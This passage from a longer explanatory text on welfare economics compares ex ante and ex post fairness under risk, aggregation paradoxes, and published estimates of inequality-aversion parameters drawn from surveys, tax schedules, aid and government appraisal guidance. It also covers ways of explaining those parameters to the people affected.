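| Plan | Heads | Tails | Geometric mean of expected utilities (ex ante) | Expected geometric mean (ex post) |
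|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth gets the prize | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss for the prize | (9, 1) | (1, 9) | 5 | 3 |
| Shared luck | (9, 9) | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin for a prize is better than giving it to one person, because the toss gives the other person a fair chance. The ex post score is the same for both options, since one person ends up with 9 and the other with 1 either way. The philosopher John Broome added that shared luck, where both people win or both lose, seems better still because it offers the same chances as the coin toss without any inequality afterwards. The ex ante score is the same for shared luck and the coin toss.

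Fleurbaey mentions a proposal by Elchanan Ben Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler to use a weighted sum of the two kinds of score. With equal weights, the plans in the table score 3, 4 and 5, which matches the intuitive order. The drawback is a second parameter, the weight on fair chances compared with fair outcomes.

Hammond objected that the ex ante approach makes a planner inconsistent over time. If the coin comes up heads, the planner is about to give Ruth 9 and Sam 1, which scores 3, while another toss would score 5. By the same reasoning, the planner should toss a third time, and a fourth. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that decisions can depend on the past, so there is no reason to toss again once Sam has had a fair chance. This answer seems natural, but it gives up the principle that only future possibilities matter.

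Fleurbaey also questions Diamond's intuition, using the example of a device with the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ruth, using the device is the same as giving the prize to Ruth, and an impartial planner would judge it equally good if the name were Sam. Making the name unreadable should therefore make no difference. A coin about to fall in a particular way is much like this device, because one person is bound to win and the planner doesn't know which. Fleurbaey suspects that giving the prize directly to Ruth seems worse than tossing a coin because we imagine favouritism. If an earlier toss had selected Ruth, a new one would add little.

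This is a good argument against treating chances as benefits, but it does not show that a fair procedure has no value. Broome suggests counting unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, and therefore as part of the outcome. The ex post approach can then distinguish a coin toss from favouritism, if somebody decides how much a fair chance is worth.

The main objection to the ex post approach is that it can override a preference everyone shares. Suppose the planner can either toss the coin or give Ruth and Sam 4 each for certain. Ruth and Sam both expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it. But the ex post score of the toss is 3, so the planner imposes the certain 4.

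Fleurbaey replies that Ruth and Sam agree only because neither knows who will lose. A fully informed planner would see that one of them would fall to 1, and an impartial planner can see this without knowing which one. Greaves cites other reasons to doubt ex ante Pareto. Adler and Chris Sanchirico argue that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject it. Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont think that a planner should defer to people's tastes but not necessarily to their beliefs. For example, if Ruth is sure the coin will land heads and Sam is sure it will land tails, both will welcome a bet that only one of them can win.

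Mongin and Pivato explain that the ex ante and ex post approaches are compatible when everyone shares the same probabilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but not when people have their own. People's beliefs usually do differ, so even a utilitarian planner who uses a plain sum has to choose between respecting people's expectations and applying one consistent set of probabilities.

Under risk, the ex post approach also depends on whether the formula includes the power mean's final root, which doesn't affect rankings when outcomes are certain. Fleurbaey proposes taking the expected value of the equally distributed equivalent, which includes the root. The α-fairness formula leaves it out. Suppose Ruth and Sam can have either shared luck, with equal chances of (9, 9) and (1, 1), or 4 each for certain. The expected geometric mean is 5 for shared luck and 4 for the certain outcome. But the expected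 sum of logarithms, which is the α-fairness score at α = 1, is 2.20 for shared luck and 2.77 for the certain outcome. The ranking reverses even though neither plan involves any inequality. A programmer who averages α-fairness scores over simulated futures therefore adds an aversion to risk, perhaps without intending to.

Choices about saving lives show how strongly people can feel about whether inequality is judged before or after the outcome is known. Suppose that 10 people each face a 50 per cent risk of death, while another 990 each face a risk of 1 per cent. A government can cut the risk by 10 percentage points for each of the 10, or by about 0.1 points for each of the 990. Either policy saves one life on average, but an ex ante approach, which compares people's prospects before the outcome is known, favours helping the 10 because that makes the chances of survival more equal. Fleurbaey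 thinks this largely explains why people pay more to rescue identified victims than to prevent future deaths, as Thomas Schelling described in 1968. But Ralph Keeney observed that many people would accept one certain death to avoid a 50 per cent chance of two, which means they prefer an unequal outcome to the risk of a greater loss.

Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, apply the ex ante approach to family background. They group people by their parents' income, treat the range of incomes in each group as its members' prospects, and take a soft-min of the groups' expected log incomes. In one of their examples, everyone earns either $1 or $2. Of the 20 per cent of people with rich parents, 90 per cent earn $2, compared with 40 per cent of those with poor parents. Half the population earns each amount, as in a society where everyone has even odds,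 so any function that depends only on final incomes scores the two societies equally.

With the soft-min parameter at 1, the society with unequal chances is as good as one where everyone earns $1.40, compared with $1.41 when chances are equal. As the parameter grows without limit, the figure for unequal chances falls to $1.32. In American data, Wienand and colleagues find that few comparisons between birth cohorts or regions hold over even a narrow range of parameter values.

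### Many small gains against one large loss

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on a worker called Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing Jones means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we should not make Jones wait until the match is over, however many people are watching.

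No power mean with finite η guarantees that result. Suppose one person falls from 5 to 1 so that some number of others can each rise from 100 to 101.

| η | People who must gain 1 unit to outweigh the loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 162 |
| 2 | 8,081 |
| 3 | About 487,000 |
| 5 | About 2.6 billion |

Raising η only increases the number of people whose gains are needed to justify a loss. An η above 1 limits how much one person's gain can justify, but the gains of many people still add up. The same is true of soft-min at any finite t. Maximin protects the person at 5 completely, but it also ranks raising that person to 5.01 as an improvement when this brings everyone else down from 100 to 6.

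Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, look for a theory between these extremes. Such a theory is hard to find. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, prove that two modest principles conflict. The non-aggregation principle requires that a large gain to one badly-off person can outweigh tiny losses to any number of well-off people. The aggregation principle requires that large gains to everyone else can outweigh a small loss to one person.

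The conflict also depends on replication invariance, which means that copying the whole population several times does not change which of two distributions is better. The other assumptions are the Pigou–Dalton principle and weak Pareto, which means that a change that benefits everyone is an improvement.

A numerical example can illustrate the proof in Sakamoto's *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2023). The example starts with a town where one person has 5 and everyone else has 100.

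1. A policy takes 1 unit from the poor person and gives 10 to each of the others. Suppose the aggregation principle approves it.
2. By replication invariance, the policy is also an improvement for 56 identical towns together. The 56 poor people now have 4 each, and everyone else has 110.
3. A second policy takes 1 unit from every rich person and gives 5 to one of the poor. Suppose the non-aggregation principle approves this however many rich people there are.
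4. Sharing those 5 units equally among the 56 poor people does no harm, by the Pigou–Dalton principle. Each gains about 0.09.
5. After the last two steps have happened 11 times, the poor have 4.98 each and the rich have 99.

Every step was at least as good as the one before, but everyone is worse off than at the start. Someone who keeps the other assumptions must therefore give up aggregation or non-aggregation. Fleurbaey and Tungodden show that keeping non-aggregation leads to maximin.

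Sakamoto instead drops replication invariance, in a version of the paper revised in 2025. Large gains can then outweigh one person's small loss if they reach a large enough proportion of the population, rather than a fixed number of people. Sakamoto's function is

V = λ × (sum of uᵢ − θ over everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average utility)

where θ is a poverty threshold and λ, which may vary with the size of the population, sets how much protection people below it receive. The shortfall below θ is a total, while everything else enters as an average. A poor person's gain therefore does not fade into insignificance as the population grows. With λ = 0.2, raising one poor person by 1 unit justifies taking up to a quarter of a unit from everyone else, in a population of any large size.

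Without replication invariance, two identical towns can each approve a project that a national government would reject for both, even though all three use the same function and the same λ. Suppose a project takes 1 unit from one person below the threshold in a large town and gives 0.4 units to everyone else. With λ = 0.2, the town's score rises by 0.12, so the town should approve the project. If the two towns' projects are considered together, the combined score falls by 0.08, because the total shortfall doubles while the average gain stays the same.

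The function also doesn't always protect an individual from great harm. Sakamoto gives an example named after Omelas, Ursula Le Guin's fictional city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. With θ = 0 and λ = 0.2, pushing one person from 0 to −100 so that millions of others rise from 100 to 200 increases the score from 80 to 140. Sakamoto replies that human well-being probably has limits, and that real policies seldom offer such a choice. Counting everyone's utility on a curve that levels off would also prevent the Omelas result, but large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

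## What values people and governments have given the parameter

Anyone who uses a power mean must choose a number for inequality aversion, and few people have one in mind. Researchers have tried to infer it from survey answers, tax schedules, foreign aid and the spread of incomes. Almost all of them estimate ε, which applies to incomes or other measured outcomes and combines the diminishing value of money with priority for the worse-off.

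*Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy* (Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, 2024) collected 435 estimates from 24 studies. All but one of the studies found positive values, and there was little support for values above 3. If the figures for Ruth, Sam and Tess were incomes, option A would win at values below 0.79, option B between 0.79 and 2.55, and option C above 2.55, so published estimates could justify any of the three.

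### Choices in surveys

Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, asked 363 students to imagine working for an environmental agency. A sand company wants to close some forest to the public, either in a region with 15 per cent forest cover or in one with 10 per cent. The students first compared closing an area the size of 10 football pitches in the greener region with closing one square metre in the less green region. The second area then grew in steps to 10 pitches, and the size at which a student switched choices gives that student's ε. The average ε was 2.9. Someone with that value would consider losing 10 pitches in the greener region about as bad as losing 3 in the other.

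Other questions compared a change today with a change in 20 years. The average ε was 2.0 when the environment was getting worse and 1.4 when it was getting better, after allowing for a general preference for earlier benefits. The values were similar for forests, clean air and fertile soil, and the results of a replication with 183 other students were mostly consistent with these.

The questionnaire took 90 minutes, including 30 minutes at the start to train students to think about trade-offs. Venmans and Groom then discarded 27 per cent of the switching points as inconsistent. They rejected, for example, a preference for closing 10 pitches in the greener region over closing a single square metre in the other. They took this as a sign that the student could not make trade-offs, but a student applying maximin would give the same answer. They also rejected answers that favoured the greener region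 when the two areas were the same size. The average of 2.9 therefore excludes people with extreme views in both directions.

Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016), in *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, surveyed 913 Americans online but did not claim that the sample was representative. Respondents chose between two clean-up programmes for a state with two regions. One programme left the regions with unequal risks of cancer or lung disease, and the other left them with equal risks. If a respondent chose equal risks, the survey raised that shared risk level until the respondent switched.

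Suppose the unequal risks are 1 and 9, and someone would accept a risk of up to 7.5 for everybody instead. That is 50 per cent above the average of 5, and it corresponds to an ε of about 2.8 in Sheriff and Maguire's version for harms. The median respondent would also accept a 50 per cent increase in average risk, whether or not the programme affected their own family. But 30 per cent of respondents always chose equal risks, even when the unequal programme was better for both regions. No value of ε fits those choices, because even under maximin, a change that helps everyone is an improvement.

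For income, Cropper and colleagues used a leaky-bucket task. They asked whether respondents would take $1,000 from each household in the top 40 per cent to give $1,000 to each household in the bottom 40 per cent. They then reduced the amount each bottom household would receive to $750, $500, $250 and $100. The same respondents cared less about equality of income than about equality of health risk. The mean respondent would accept a 22 per cent higher average risk in exchange for equality, but only a 5 per cent lower average income.

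Leaky-bucket tasks usually give low values. *The Atlas of Inequality Aversion* (Kot and Paradowski, 2022) cites 0.25 and 0.5 from two earlier experiments. At 0.25, a transfer from someone with $5,000 to someone with $1,000 is worth making even if about a third of the money is lost on the way, and at 0.5 even if just over half is lost.

People seem more egalitarian when they choose between whole societies, one of them more equal but with a lower average income. Fleurbaey and Zambrano report that Hurley and colleagues used such choices in 2020 and found an average parameter of 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. Respondents who might have to live in the society they choose could prefer equality just to protect themselves from being poor. Del Campo and colleagues note that Hurley and colleagues controlled for this, but not every such study has.

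The values of ε for health can be much larger. In an online survey of the English public, published in 2017, Matthew Robson and colleagues found a median ε of 10.95 for years of life adjusted for health. Lifetimes differ much less than incomes do, so an ε this large has a less extreme effect on health than it would on income. Suppose the poorest fifth of people can expect 62 healthy years and the richest fifth 74. With an ε of 10.95, an extra year for someone in the poorest fifth counts about 7 times as much as one for someone in the richest. With an ε of 1.3, it would count only 1.26 times as much.

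The median for the Kolm–Pollak function in the same survey was 0.15 per year of healthy life, which gives a ratio of about 6 across this 12-year gap.

### Taxes, aid and the shape of incomes

A tax schedule can also give a value for ε, if we assume we know what the legislators were aiming at. The equal-sacrifice method assumes that they wanted income tax to cost every taxpayer the same amount of utility. It follows that

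ε = ln(1 − marginal rate) / ln(1 − average rate)

where the average rate is the share of income that a person pays in tax, and the marginal rate is the share they would pay of the next pound. If these are 20 and 30 per cent, ε is 1.6. Kot and Paradowski cite a study of 20 OECD countries with values from 1 in Ireland to 1.79 in Austria, and other studies that put the United Kingdom between about 1.4 and 1.5.

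A flat tax always gives an ε of 1, even if legislators chose it because it was easy to collect. Equal sacrifice is also an odd aim for anyone who prioritizes the worse-off, since it requires the poorest taxpayers to give up as much utility as the richest. The method therefore assumes that equal sacrifice is fair in order to estimate the strength of a different view of fairness, priority for the worse-off.

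The inverse-optimum method assumes instead that the government weighed equality against the work that taxes discourage, and finds the ε for which the actual taxes would be the best possible. The result depends on how strongly people are thought to respond to taxes. The method also assumes that the government was pursuing social welfare, but Del Campo and colleagues point out that tax schedules partly reflect political power and bargaining. Estimates of ε from whole tax systems mostly fall between 1 and 2.

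Foreign aid suggests lower values. In the projects that Del Campo and colleagues reviewed, an average of 79 per cent of the aid was lost on the way. For Danish education aid to Zambia the figure was 94 per cent, from which they infer an ε of 0.67. The value is low despite the large loss because the gap in consumption between the two countries was so wide that an ε of 1 would have justified losing about 98 per cent.

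This calculation treats the actual leak as the largest that Denmark would have accepted. If Denmark would have accepted a larger one, its ε is higher than the calculated value. If Danish officials didn't know about the leak, the figure isn't evidence of their values.

Kot and Paradowski estimate ε from the shape of the income distribution. They assume that voters in a democracy choose among policies with different values of ε, so incomes after taxes and benefits reflect the winning value. They fit a smooth curve to those incomes. If the curve puts many people close to zero income, the welfare formula becomes infinite at high values of ε. They rule out those values and take the midpoint of the remaining range, so if ε has to be below 4, their estimate is 2. They produced 388 estimates for 55 countries.

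The cut-off comes from the curve, not from voters' opinions. In a real population, which is finite, the formula gives a finite value at every ε if everyone has some income. The midpoint is used because nobody knows where in the interval the true value lies. The method measures how few people are very poor, which may result from a country's values but also from its history or its industries. Kot and Paradowski found that higher aversion went with lower inequality in about 90 per cent of cases, but this only weakly supports the method because both are calculated from the same incomes.

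Kot and Paradowski describe an earlier study that shows how much such assumptions can matter. It assumed that every country deliberately reaches the same level of inequality, as measured by Atkinson's index, and solved for the ε that would make this true in each country. Across 96 countries and seven assumed levels, the resulting values ranged from 0.194 to 193.

### Why the values differ

| Source of the estimate | ε | Most to take from someone twice as well off to give 1 unit |
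|---|---|---|
| Two early leaky-bucket experiments | 0.25 and 0.5 | 1.2 and 1.4 |
| Danish education aid to Zambia | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| Income taxes in 20 countries | 1 to 1.79 | 2 to 3.5 |
| Students, environment improving over time | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Students, environment worsening over time | 2.0 | 4 |
| Students, two regions today | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Income distributions, Ontario | 3.27 | 9.6 |
| Years of healthy life, England | 10.95 | About 2,000 |

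The last row shows why a value chosen for one kind of outcome shouldn't be used for another. An ε of 10.95 seems reasonable for lifetimes of 62 and 74 years, but for incomes it would allow taking about $2,000 from someone to give $1 to a person with half as much. Values chosen for incomes don't suit utility scores either, because those scores may already reflect the diminishing value of money.

Del Campo and colleagues found no visible difference between hypothetical and real choices. Whether the choice had an identifiable loser mattered more. Values were usually above 1 when people judged a whole tax system or income distribution, and below 1 when money came from a particular person, group or country. People may dislike imposing a loss on someone they can identify, or they may care less about inequality across borders. One study used the global income distribution without saying who would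 pay, and found values between 2 and 3, which suggests that identifying the loser matters more than whether the inequality crosses borders.

In climate policy, an American official who sees emission cuts as a transfer to poorer countries might choose a value below 1, as in the foreign-aid studies, while one who sees them as reducing global inequality might choose 2 or more. The lower value implies a smaller benefit to the United States from cutting emissions, and so less reason to cut them.

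Venmans and Groom asked about separate changes in two regions instead of a transfer between them, so that neither region gained at the other's expense. Their students' answers still depended on the wording. ε was 0.40 higher for gains than for losses when the question was about two regions today, but 0.26 lower for gains when it was about a greener future.

In the same study, students who had voted for green, social democratic or far-left parties were more averse than other students to inequality between regions today, but less averse to inequality between the present and a greener future. Someone can want more redistribution today and also want to protect future generations who may be better off, but a single parameter can't express both views, since a higher ε gives less weight to anyone who will be richer, including people in the future. Centrist and liberal-right voters gave more similar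 values in the two settings, so a formula with one ε fits their views better.

Students' aversion to inequality between regions varied little with how much they said they cared about inequality. It averaged 2.5 in the least concerned quarter and 2.6 in the most concerned quarter.

Averaging these views requires choosing whether to average ε itself or the trade-offs it implies. Suppose half of a group has an ε of 0 and the other half has an ε of 4. The mean ε is 2, which allows taking up to 4 units from someone twice as well off to give 1 unit to someone worse off. But the two halves would allow taking up to 1 and 16 units, and the average of those is 8.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.1. A mean also can't include people who support maximin, because their ε is infinite, but a median can as long as they are a minority.

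### What governments use

The British government publishes its number. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the guidance for judging public spending proposals, lets analysts multiply gains and losses by a weight that depends on income:

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

Household income and median income are both adjusted for household size. People on half the median income get a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, and people on twice the median get 0.41. Suppose a project gives £1,000 to households on half the median and costs households at the median £2,000. The project has a net loss of £1,000 without weights and a net gain of about £460 with them. Analysts have to show both results.

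HM Treasury justifies the weights by diminishing marginal utility and describes the parameter's value, 1.3, as an estimate from a review of international evidence. So the official reason is utilitarian, and the formula gives no further priority to people whose lives are going badly.

For comparisons over time, however, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets the corresponding parameter at 1.0, although the newer estimates it cites are 1.3 and 1.5. The parameter helps determine the discount rate, the annual percentage by which analysts reduce future costs and benefits. The guidance assumes that consumption per person will grow by 2 per cent a year, so a parameter of 1 adds 2 percentage points to the rate, bringing it to 3.5 per cent. A benefit of £1,000 in 30 years is then worth £356 today. With the students' 2.9, the rate would be 7.3 per cent and the benefit would be worth about £121.

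In an independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a single value for both purposes. They consider anything from 1 to 1.5 plausible and propose 1.25, partly for simplicity. At 1.25, someone on half the median income would get a weight of 2.38, and the plausible range gives weights from 2 to 2.83. At a weight of 2, the project above would only break even. In 2021, Groom and other researchers found that students did not use one value for both purposes. That finding is compatible with the recommendation if the parameter describes how much good money does, but harder to reconcile with it if the parameter is supposed to represent what the public thinks is fair.

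Applying the weights also requires knowing who ends up with the benefit. If a better bus service makes a poor neighbourhood more attractive, landlords may capture part of the gain through higher rents. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) presents a study of such effects.

The United States briefly had a similar policy. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance for analysing regulations, to let agencies weight costs and benefits by income. The office recommended a value of 1.4, also as an estimate of diminishing marginal utility. This value gives a weight of 2.64 at half the median income. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version, which calls for a description of who gains and who loses but provides no income weights.

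England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether treatments are worth their cost, has chosen not to set a value for the parameter. Since May 2025, companies have been able to submit an analysis of how a treatment's benefits are spread across social groups. But NICE's *Support document* (2025) tells them not to apply inequality aversion weights to quality-adjusted life years, its standard measure of health gains. According to a letter quoted in Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025), NICE does not think the evidence for such weights is robust enough.

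Instead, a committee can decide that a treatment reduces health inequality enough to justify a higher price for each year gained. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026) describes the first two cases. One committee accepted that pembrolizumab for cervical cancer could reduce health inequalities, and that this could affect the acceptable price. Another concluded that zanidatamab for bile duct cancer would make a negligible difference.

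NICE is right that the evidence on ε is weak, but adding up life years without weights still sets ε to 0. A committee that then accepts a higher price is applying a weight without stating its size. Patients can challenge a published weight of 3 more easily than a committee's impression that an effect is substantial.

### Should planners use the value that people hold?

Venmans and Groom accept that majority support does not make a principle of justice correct, but argue that surveys should still inform the choice, because even someone convinced by the theory behind a welfare function needs a parameter value to use it. They also appeal to Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people test general principles against their judgements about particular cases and revise either until the two agree. Rawls had individuals in mind, but some philosophers and economists extend the idea to whole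 societies. On that view, experts' values are acceptable only if the wider public can endorse them.

Del Campo and colleagues argue that if a government's taxes imply an ε of 1.5 and its climate policy uses 0.5, the government owes people an explanation for treating similar inequalities differently. Inferring ε from existing policies can expose such conflicts even if none of the policies is fair.

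They acknowledge that treating existing policies as evidence of what is right is "a heroic assumption", because all of those policies might be bad. A country where rich people write the tax laws would probably have a low implied ε, and using that value elsewhere would extend their influence to decisions about hospitals and flood defences. Values from foreign aid have a similar flaw, since they come from the donors' decisions and leave out the recipients' views.

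Surveys are better in this respect because researchers can ask people about a situation in which they have nothing at stake. But as Venmans and Groom acknowledge, the answers still mix two beliefs: that forest matters more where there is less of it, and that people with less deserve priority. The first is partly a question of fact, which the public can get wrong.

More seriously, many people's answers do not fit the formula. The students' values changed with the timing of the benefit and with whether it was a gain or a loss, so Venmans and Groom doubt the standard framework itself. Nearly a third of Cropper and colleagues' respondents gave answers that no ε can represent. A planner who uses the average value in a power mean can't claim to be doing what these people wanted.

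Some economists start from principles instead. One principle holds that taking a given percentage of a richer person's income and raising a poorer person's income by the same percentage is always an improvement, as long as the richer person stays ahead. If one person has 20 and another has 10, a 10% transfer takes 2 from the first and gives 1 to the second. Accepting such transfers in every case requires an ε of at least 2. A weaker version, which uses percentages of people's incomes after the transfer, requires at least 1. Del Campo and colleagues found that most principles of this kind point to 1 or more, but that none sets an upper limit compatible with all the others.

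Principles are easier to debate than survey averages, but people decide whether to accept a principle partly by looking at what it implies in particular cases, and surveys can help with that. They are much better at showing that hardly anyone accepts what a certain parameter value implies than at choosing between 1.25 and 1.3. They can also show that two groups disagree for reasons that a compromise value would hide, as with the students who wanted more equality today but did not want to discount the future.

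## Explaining the parameter to the people affected

People can accept or reject a value of η only if they know how it would affect them. Ruth learns nothing from "η = 2", but there are several ways to explain it so that Ruth can judge it. The table below does this for a power mean.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ruth, Sam and Tess get | 2, 10 and 12 | 4, 7 and 10 | 5, 6 and 7 |
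| Values of η that rank it first | Below 0.79 | 0.79 to 2.55 | Above 2.55 |
| Average loss worth accepting to make everyone in option A equal | Under 1.4 | 1.4 to 4.3 | Over 4.3 |
| Most to take from someone twice as well off to give 1 unit | Under 1.7 | 1.7 to 5.9 | Over 5.9 |
| Share one person keeps if another gains without limit | None | None to 64% | Over 64% |

If the choice among these three options is the only decision, Ruth, Sam and Tess need only the first row and can ignore the parameter. But planners often fix η for many later decisions whose options nobody knows yet, and then the people affected also have to judge what η means in general.

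The loss row uses the equally distributed equivalent. Someone who would let the average in option A fall from 8 to 5 to make everyone equal accepts a loss of 3 units per person, and so ranks B first. The acceptable loss depends heavily on the example. With η = 3, it is 4.65 units per person in option A but only 0.17 in option C, so a planner who illustrated η = 3 with option C would make it look harmless.

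The transfer row applies Okun's leaky bucket to very small transfers. Someone who would take at most 3 units from one person to give 1 unit to another who is half as well off has an η of about 1.6 and also ranks B first.

Another approach is to report what each setting does to summary figures. *Fair Influence Maximization* (Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) did this for landslide preparedness in Sitka, Alaska, where the task was to choose residents who would pass on information. Across the parameter settings, the gap between the best-reached and worst-reached communities fell from 26 per cent to 4 per cent as the loss in total reach rose from 5 per cent to 36 per cent. Residents can argue about those figures without knowing any welfare economics, though the figures do not show which community loses.

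Sundar, Deka and Bent (2024), in *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems*, complain that planners often cannot tell in advance which α will give the trade-off they want. Engineers usually solve the problem for several values of α, then check the results with a fairness index. Sundar and colleagues propose that the planner instead choose a fairness level from 0 to 1 and maximise efficiency among the options that reach it. This level converts directly into Jain's index, a common measure of evenness.

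A scale from 0 to 1 is harder to interpret than it looks. The threshold Δ also looks easy to read, and it is at least in units of utility. On the 0-to-1 scale, option A scores 0.72, B scores 0.87 and C scores 0.98. If efficiency means the total, a planner who asked for 0.7, which sounds fairly fair, would get option A, where Tess has six times as much as Ruth. The scale also measures only evenness, so giving everyone 1 unit scores higher than option C, although all three people would be worse off.

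### Protected income

The last row of the table uses the test that Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose. They start from equality and ask how much one person may lose so that another can gain without limit. They call the loss "collateral damage" and what the first person is sure to keep "protected income".

When η is above 1, a power mean ranks options by the sum of u^(1−η), and a smaller sum is better. If both people start at y, the sum is 2y^(1−η). As one person's utility grows without limit, that person's term shrinks towards zero, so the other person's term can grow until it equals the original sum by itself. The lowest level x that the other person can reach is therefore given by

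x^(1−η) = 2y^(1−η), or x = 2^(1/(1−η)) × y

This person keeps a quarter of their starting level when η = 1.5, half when η = 2 and about 71 per cent when η = 3. These shares are the same at every starting level.

When η is 1 or less, the richer person's term has no upper limit, so no share is protected. If η = 0.5 and both people start with 10, one can lose everything once the other reaches 40.

The formula can also be used to find η from the share that someone thinks a person should always keep. A share of half gives an η of 2, and a share of 90 per cent gives an η of about 7.6. In the running example, protecting any share at all requires an η above 1, which is enough to rule out option A.

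For soft-min, the condition is e^(−t·x) = 2e^(−t·y), which gives

x = y − (ln 2)/t

The largest possible loss is therefore a fixed number of units, (ln 2)/t, and anyone who starts at or below that level can lose everything. With t = 0.25 it is about 2.8, so someone who starts at 10 keeps at least 7.2, but someone who starts at 2 can lose everything. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this a serious disadvantage of soft-min, although the range of starting levels affected shrinks as t grows. Their objection assumes that zero means having nothing, since "losing everything" has no clear meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero.

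This makes t easy to choose, because people can state the largest loss they would allow. In the running example, an answer above 4.8 units ranks A first, an answer between 1.6 and 4.8 ranks B first, and an answer below 1.6 ranks C first.

Many people would want to protect a larger share of a low income than of a high one. Neither family does that, since a power mean protects the same share at every level and soft-min protects a smaller share of low incomes. Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a third family, in which each person's contribution to the sum is

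[ln(y/c)]^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is a minimum income, and γ has to be above 1 to protect anything more than that minimum. The protected income is y^β × c^(1−β), where β = 2^(1/(1−γ)). With γ = 2 and a minimum of $1,000, someone on $4,000 keeps at least $2,000, or half, while someone on $100,000 keeps at least $10,000, or a tenth. People have to agree on c as well as γ, and the formula does not cover anyone below the minimum.

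### When the promise is weaker than it sounds

The promise "You will keep at least half" holds for η = 2 only when one other person gains. Fleurbaey and Zambrano show that if two people gain without limit, the guaranteed share falls to 3^(1/(1−η)), which is a third for η = 2 and 58 per cent for η = 3. The same argument with k gainers gives (k + 1)^(1/(1−η)). With 999 gainers and η = 2, the remaining person is guaranteed only a thousandth, and a guarantee of half would require an η of about 11. A planner who uses a two-person example to explain η to a city should say that the guarantee applies only to two people, because otherwise residents will think they have a protection that the formula does not provide.

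The promise also changes if people start out unequal. Fleurbaey and Zambrano first replace the unequal levels with their equally distributed equivalent and then apply the rule for equal levels. Under option A, Ruth has 2 and Sam has 10. With η = 2, the equivalent is 3.33 and the protected level is half of that, 1.67. Either person can fall to 1.67 if the other gains without limit, so Ruth keeps 83 per cent and Sam keeps 17 per cent. The percentages differ because the formula protects the same level for both, and the poorer person starts closer to it.

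In many applications, scores also have a maximum, such as 10 on a satisfaction survey or 100 per cent on an accuracy test, which limits how much anyone can gain. Suppose two people start at 6 and nobody can have more than 12.

| η | Lowest level if the other person gains without limit | Lowest level if the other person rises to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
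| 3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

If the quantity being aggregated has a maximum, the sharp line at η = 1 disappears, and so does most of Fleurbaey and Zambrano's case against values of 1 or less. Their case is much stronger for incomes. With η = 2, one person's rise from 10 to 1,000 offsets another's fall from 10 to 5.03, which is very close to 5, the limit however much the first person gains.

Even when scores have a maximum, gains to many people can outweigh a severe loss to one. With η = 2, raising ten people from 6 to 12 offsets one other person's fall from 6 to 1. A planner would then do better to ask about realistic gains to a realistic number of people.

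### How the question shapes the answer

Setting η = 2 means accepting a tiny transfer from someone twice as well off even if 75 per cent of it is lost. It also means accepting transfers in which the richer person loses the same percentage of what they have as the poorer person gains, which waste only 50 per cent between the same two people. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that the percentage version sounds reasonable to people who might balk at the 75 per cent leak.

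The two descriptions can also mislead analysts. For example, a survey respondent might agree to take 2 units from someone with 20 to give 1 unit to someone with 10. The formula for tiny transfers converts this answer into an η of about 1, but if the respondent would accept every such percentage transfer, their η is at least 2.

Fleurbaey and Zambrano suspect that their own question pushes people towards higher values. It asks about protected income, which draws attention to what one person loses and makes inequality look bad, whereas a leaky-bucket question draws attention to waste and makes redistribution look bad. This guess is plausible, but they have not tested it. They recommend that surveys use both kinds of question.

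Experiments on health show that presentation matters. In *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?* (Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2017), 52 people in discussion groups and 83 online chose between health programmes for the richest and poorest fifths of England. When the discussion groups considered reminders for bowel cancer screening instead of an unnamed programme, the proportion with extreme inequality aversion fell by 19 percentage points. The screening question came last, so practice may explain part of the drop. The proportion was also 11 to 21 points lower online than in the discussion groups. Stating gains in hours instead of years, or as a population total instead of an average per person, made little difference.

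In *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018) tested whether explaining the trade-off changes people's answers. They held two events in York for 30 people each. Participants compared two health programmes. The first gave the richest fifth 7 more healthy years and the poorest fifth 3. The second gave the richest fifth 3 more, while the gain for the poorest fifth started at 8 years and fell in steps to 2. At 2 years, the second programme is worse for both groups, yet some people in studies like this still prefer it because it leaves less inequality.

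Cookson and colleagues suspected that such people had focused on the gap and overlooked the total, so they randomly gave some participants a paper questionnaire and others an on-screen slider that showed what each answer implied for total health and for inequality. Everyone also watched an animated debate between characters with different principles.

Both the slider and the debate greatly reduced the share of people who gave exclusive priority to reducing inequality. The median ε was 5.4 with the slider and 10.9 on paper after the debate. At 5.4, an extra healthy year counts 2.6 times as much for someone in the poorest fifth as for someone in the richest, and at 10.9 it counts 7 times as much.

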